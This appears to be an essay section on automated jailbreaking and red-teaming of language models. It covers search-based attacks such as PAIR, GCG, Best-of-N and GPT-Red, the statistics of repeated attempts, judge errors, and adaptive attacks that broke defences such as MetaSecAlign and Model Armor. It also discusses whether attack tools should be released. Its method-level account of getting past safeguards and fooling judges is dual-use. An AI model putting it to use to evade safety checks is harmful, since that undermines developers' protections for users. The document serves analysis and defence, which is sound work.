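Researchers in jailbreaking and prompt optimisation have borrowed methods from each other. GCG took its search from AutoPrompt, and He and colleagues credit both PAIR and Pryzant and colleagues' instruction optimiser as inspirations for PRISM. Nasr and colleagues describe gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red-teaming as versions of one four-step loop. They trained their reinforcement-learning attacker with GRPO, the algorithm also used to train Qwen-Image-2.0's rewriter. In their evolutionary attack, a language model suggests the mutations, much as in EvoPrompt.

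Defenders use the loop too. A defence called RPO uses gradient-based search to find prompt text that protects a model from jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues then attacked it with their own searches, which succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests with reinforcement learning and 96% with gradients.

### An average or a single success

PRISM's problem is to find the prompt with the best average score, whereas PAIR's is to find any prompt that works once.

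A company that uses a prompt to answer customers needs it to work nearly every time, while an attacker may need only one success. A prompt that works 5% of the time is useless to the company, but an attacker who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of at least one success, if the tries are independent.

The average result matters less to anyone who can see the results and try again. Someone designing a poster can generate ten pictures and keep the best one, whereas an attacker who hides an instruction on a web page may get only one chance with each visitor's agent. How much the average matters therefore doesn't depend strictly on whether the use is harmless or harmful.

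If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, the formula puts the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. So even a very low failure rate per attempt can leave a considerable risk if an attacker can automate the attempts.

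The 39% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The second assumption is probably false, because OpenAI reports an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in a range of test environments. Suppose attacks work 1% of the time in one environment out of 20 and never work in the others. The average is still 0.05%, but 1,000 attempts in a randomly chosen environment would have only about a 5% chance of any success, because they would almost certainly succeed in the weak environment and always fail elsewhere. An attacker who learns from failures breaks the independence assumption and could do better than the formula predicts.

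Tests with thousands of attempts show how far off the formula can be. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) measured Best-of-N, an attack that sends each request many times with random changes to its characters. Against a version of Llama-2-7B protected by the CAT defence, the attack succeeded on 17.3% of requests within 1,200 attempts each. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, that figure would have reached 68% after 7,200 attempts. It reached 22.0%, so the attack kept failing on most of the requests where its first 1,200 attempts had failed.

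Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a spread of probabilities across requests. For large n, the share of requests with at least one success is then approximately:

1 − C × n^(−α)

C and α are constants that they estimate from a small number of attempts. When α is small, many requests are almost impossible to jailbreak, and the success rate rises slowly with more attempts. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

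They also found that the better attack can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker with one attempt per request, but better with 15.

Papers sometimes compare success rates based on one attempt per request with rates based on many, without making this clear. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on Llama-2-13B. The study's method selected the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a jailbreak. The best of 17 published attacks had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

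Some of those extra successes may not be real. Nguyen and colleagues say it is unclear whether repeated sampling reveals harmful answers that safety training had made rare, or produces more incoherent text that the judge mistakenly counts as a success. High randomness makes incoherent text more likely, so people would need to read the flagged answers to find out.

### Moving targets and refusals

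A prompt that produces a good picture keeps working until the developer changes the image model, but a jailbreak can also fail because the developer works to stop it. For example, OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3. When such training stops an attack, the attacker has to search again, and the old success rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable the current model is.

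Attack research also needs models that will write and grade harmful text. PRISM could use GPT-4V for both jobs without difficulty, but in PAIR, GPT-3.5 was the weakest attacker of the three tested, possibly because of its safety training. Judges can also refuse, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used one without safety training to keep refusals from distorting the results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

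These obstacles probably affect outsiders more than developers. OpenAI could train GPT-5.5 to attack, but an outside group has to find a model that won't refuse, which may not be the strongest one. Developers therefore have an advantage in finding their own models' weaknesses, and outsiders have more difficulty checking their work.

### What a wrong score costs

A rewriter trained on a score that poorly measures what users want usually produces worse pictures. BeautifulPrompt's pictures, for example, scored well for attractiveness but often left out much of what the user had asked for. The user can see that something is missing, but if the rewriter is hidden, it is hard to tell why.

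In attack research, a wrong score can make a model look easier to break than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues give the reported success rate as:

reported rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

Here, a is the true success rate, h is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The table gives the error rates that their numbers imply.

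| | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50 | 50 |
| Jailbreaks caught | 76 | 90 |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 16 | 30 |
| Reported success rate | 46 | 60 |

Model B looks considerably less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Real judges also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models.

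An attack that makes many attempts gives the judge many chances to be wrong. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't count jailbreaks the judge missed, so it can make an attack look weaker than it is.

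Missed jailbreaks matter more when a developer is testing a defence, because they make an unsafe model look safe. Gao added harmless framing around answers without changing the harmful text inside them. This reversed the verdicts of three chat-model judges 57 to 100% of the time.

A weak attack search also gives false assurance, even with a perfect judge. Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, but their adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Attack success rates against two defences based on prompting rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. For most of the 12 defences in the study, the rates originally reported were near zero. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, so faulty scoring is unlikely to explain the difference.

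A user who gets a bad picture notices at once, and a researcher can discover an inflated attack success rate by reading the model's answers. But a developer who misses a weakness in a defence may not find out until someone exploits it. Defences therefore need the most thorough checking, including a search designed specifically to break them.

### What people still do

Automation has taken over most of the repetitive work of writing, running and grading candidates. For jailbreaks, Chao and colleagues also point out that manual testing is slow and exposes testers to large amounts of toxic text.

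Most of the remaining human judgment goes into setting up the search. For PRISM, people wrote separate instructions for objects, styles and whole pictures, and decided what the judge should count as similar. For PAIR, they wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker. One set accounted for 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna, so the choice of instructions had a large effect on an attack designed to be automatic.

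The choice of test requests matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Complying with one would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A high jailbreak success rate on such a set mostly shows that the model answers ordinary questions.

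People also decide when the search stops. Stopping too early may miss a better prompt, and running too long on a few examples can overfit the prompt to them. In attack research, stopping at the first answer the judge flags saves queries but may count a judge's mistake as a success.

Someone has to decide which risks to test before any search begins. OpenAI says that when its staff plan red-teaming, they first set priorities based on a model's expected abilities, past problems and likely uses. Outside experts then refine or extend these priorities, which determine who joins the team, since testing a model's knowledge of biology takes different people from testing its knowledge of regional politics.

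It is less clear whether people are still better at finding the attacks themselves. In Nasr and colleagues' study, participants in a public competition succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. In OpenAI's test nine months later, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The two tests used different targets and scenarios, and GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the 2025 search. The competition also had more than 500 participants and counted a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded.

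Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, calls it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" compared with a human red-teamer (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He is describing a search with a set goal. OpenAI still uses human testers, partly because they find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. People seem to have lost much of their advantage at refining an attack, but there is little evidence that they have lost their advantage at deciding what to attack.

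### Whether to release the tools

Researchers who publish attack methods argue that others need them to test defences. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their algorithm, but consider it more dangerous not to publish, because without strong public attacks companies might deploy defences that only appear to work. Their results strongly support part of this argument, since most of the defences they tested had looked nearly perfect until someone attacked them properly. The results don't show how much harm the published methods have enabled, which would be much harder to measure.

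Their tests also suggest that secrecy helps a defender, but not nearly enough. The MELON defence relies on a hidden check that the attacker is supposed not to know about. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The search also got past Google's proprietary Model Armor more than 90% of the time, although it could see the detector's confidence scores.

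Releasing defensive tools also carries risks. In late 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight tools for building safeguards around a model's inputs and outputs. Fortune (2025) reports that some security experts thought the way OpenAI released them could create new vulnerabilities and give companies a false sense of security. Anyone with a copy of a safeguard can search for ways around it as often as they like without the company noticing, but outside researchers can also find and report the same weaknesses.

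The case for secrecy is stronger for a trained attacker such as GPT-Red than for an algorithm. Anyone using a published algorithm must still supply the computing power, whereas a copy of GPT-Red would come with its expensive training already done. Withholding GPT-Red probably makes attacks rarer and more expensive, but it can't prevent them all, since outsiders have already found one of its attacks independently.

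Secrecy also prevents outsiders from using GPT-Red to test other companies' models or check OpenAI's own figures. GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, a report from when GPT-4 was new, discusses the same conflict for AI models in general. Keeping a model behind an online interface makes misuse much easier to prevent but leaves outside researchers with too little access. The report suggests giving researchers only as much access as their work needs. ITPro describes a similar trusted-partner system that OpenAI has planned for models with strong hacking skills, in which only known groups can use the latest models for security work. Such a system could let approved researchers submit a model for GPT-Red to test without receiving GPT-Red's weights, though OpenAI would still choose who qualifies.

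If a government or a software host restricted general prompt optimisers such as GEPA, the restriction would burden people who tune instructions, describe pictures or build defences. The same optimiser can work on medical questions or on jailbreaks, depending on the instructions, examples and scorer its user supplies, so a rule about the software would cover both. It would also probably do little to stop attackers, because PAIR's loop is short, needs few resources to run and works with an open-weight model as the attacker.

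Even He and colleagues, whose tool describes pictures, acknowledge that malicious users might exploit it. They promised to release the code with safeguards, which may discourage casual misuse, but anyone with the code can remove them.

The company that runs the target model has better options, because it can see and limit the attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.05% chance of success, cutting an attacker off after ten attempts instead of 1,000 lowers the chance that any of them succeeds from 39% to about 0.5%. An attacker can get around such a limit by opening more accounts, or by practising on an open model and sending only the finished prompt. But the limit hardly affects people who use prompt optimisers for other purposes, since it applies only to accounts that repeatedly try to break the rules.
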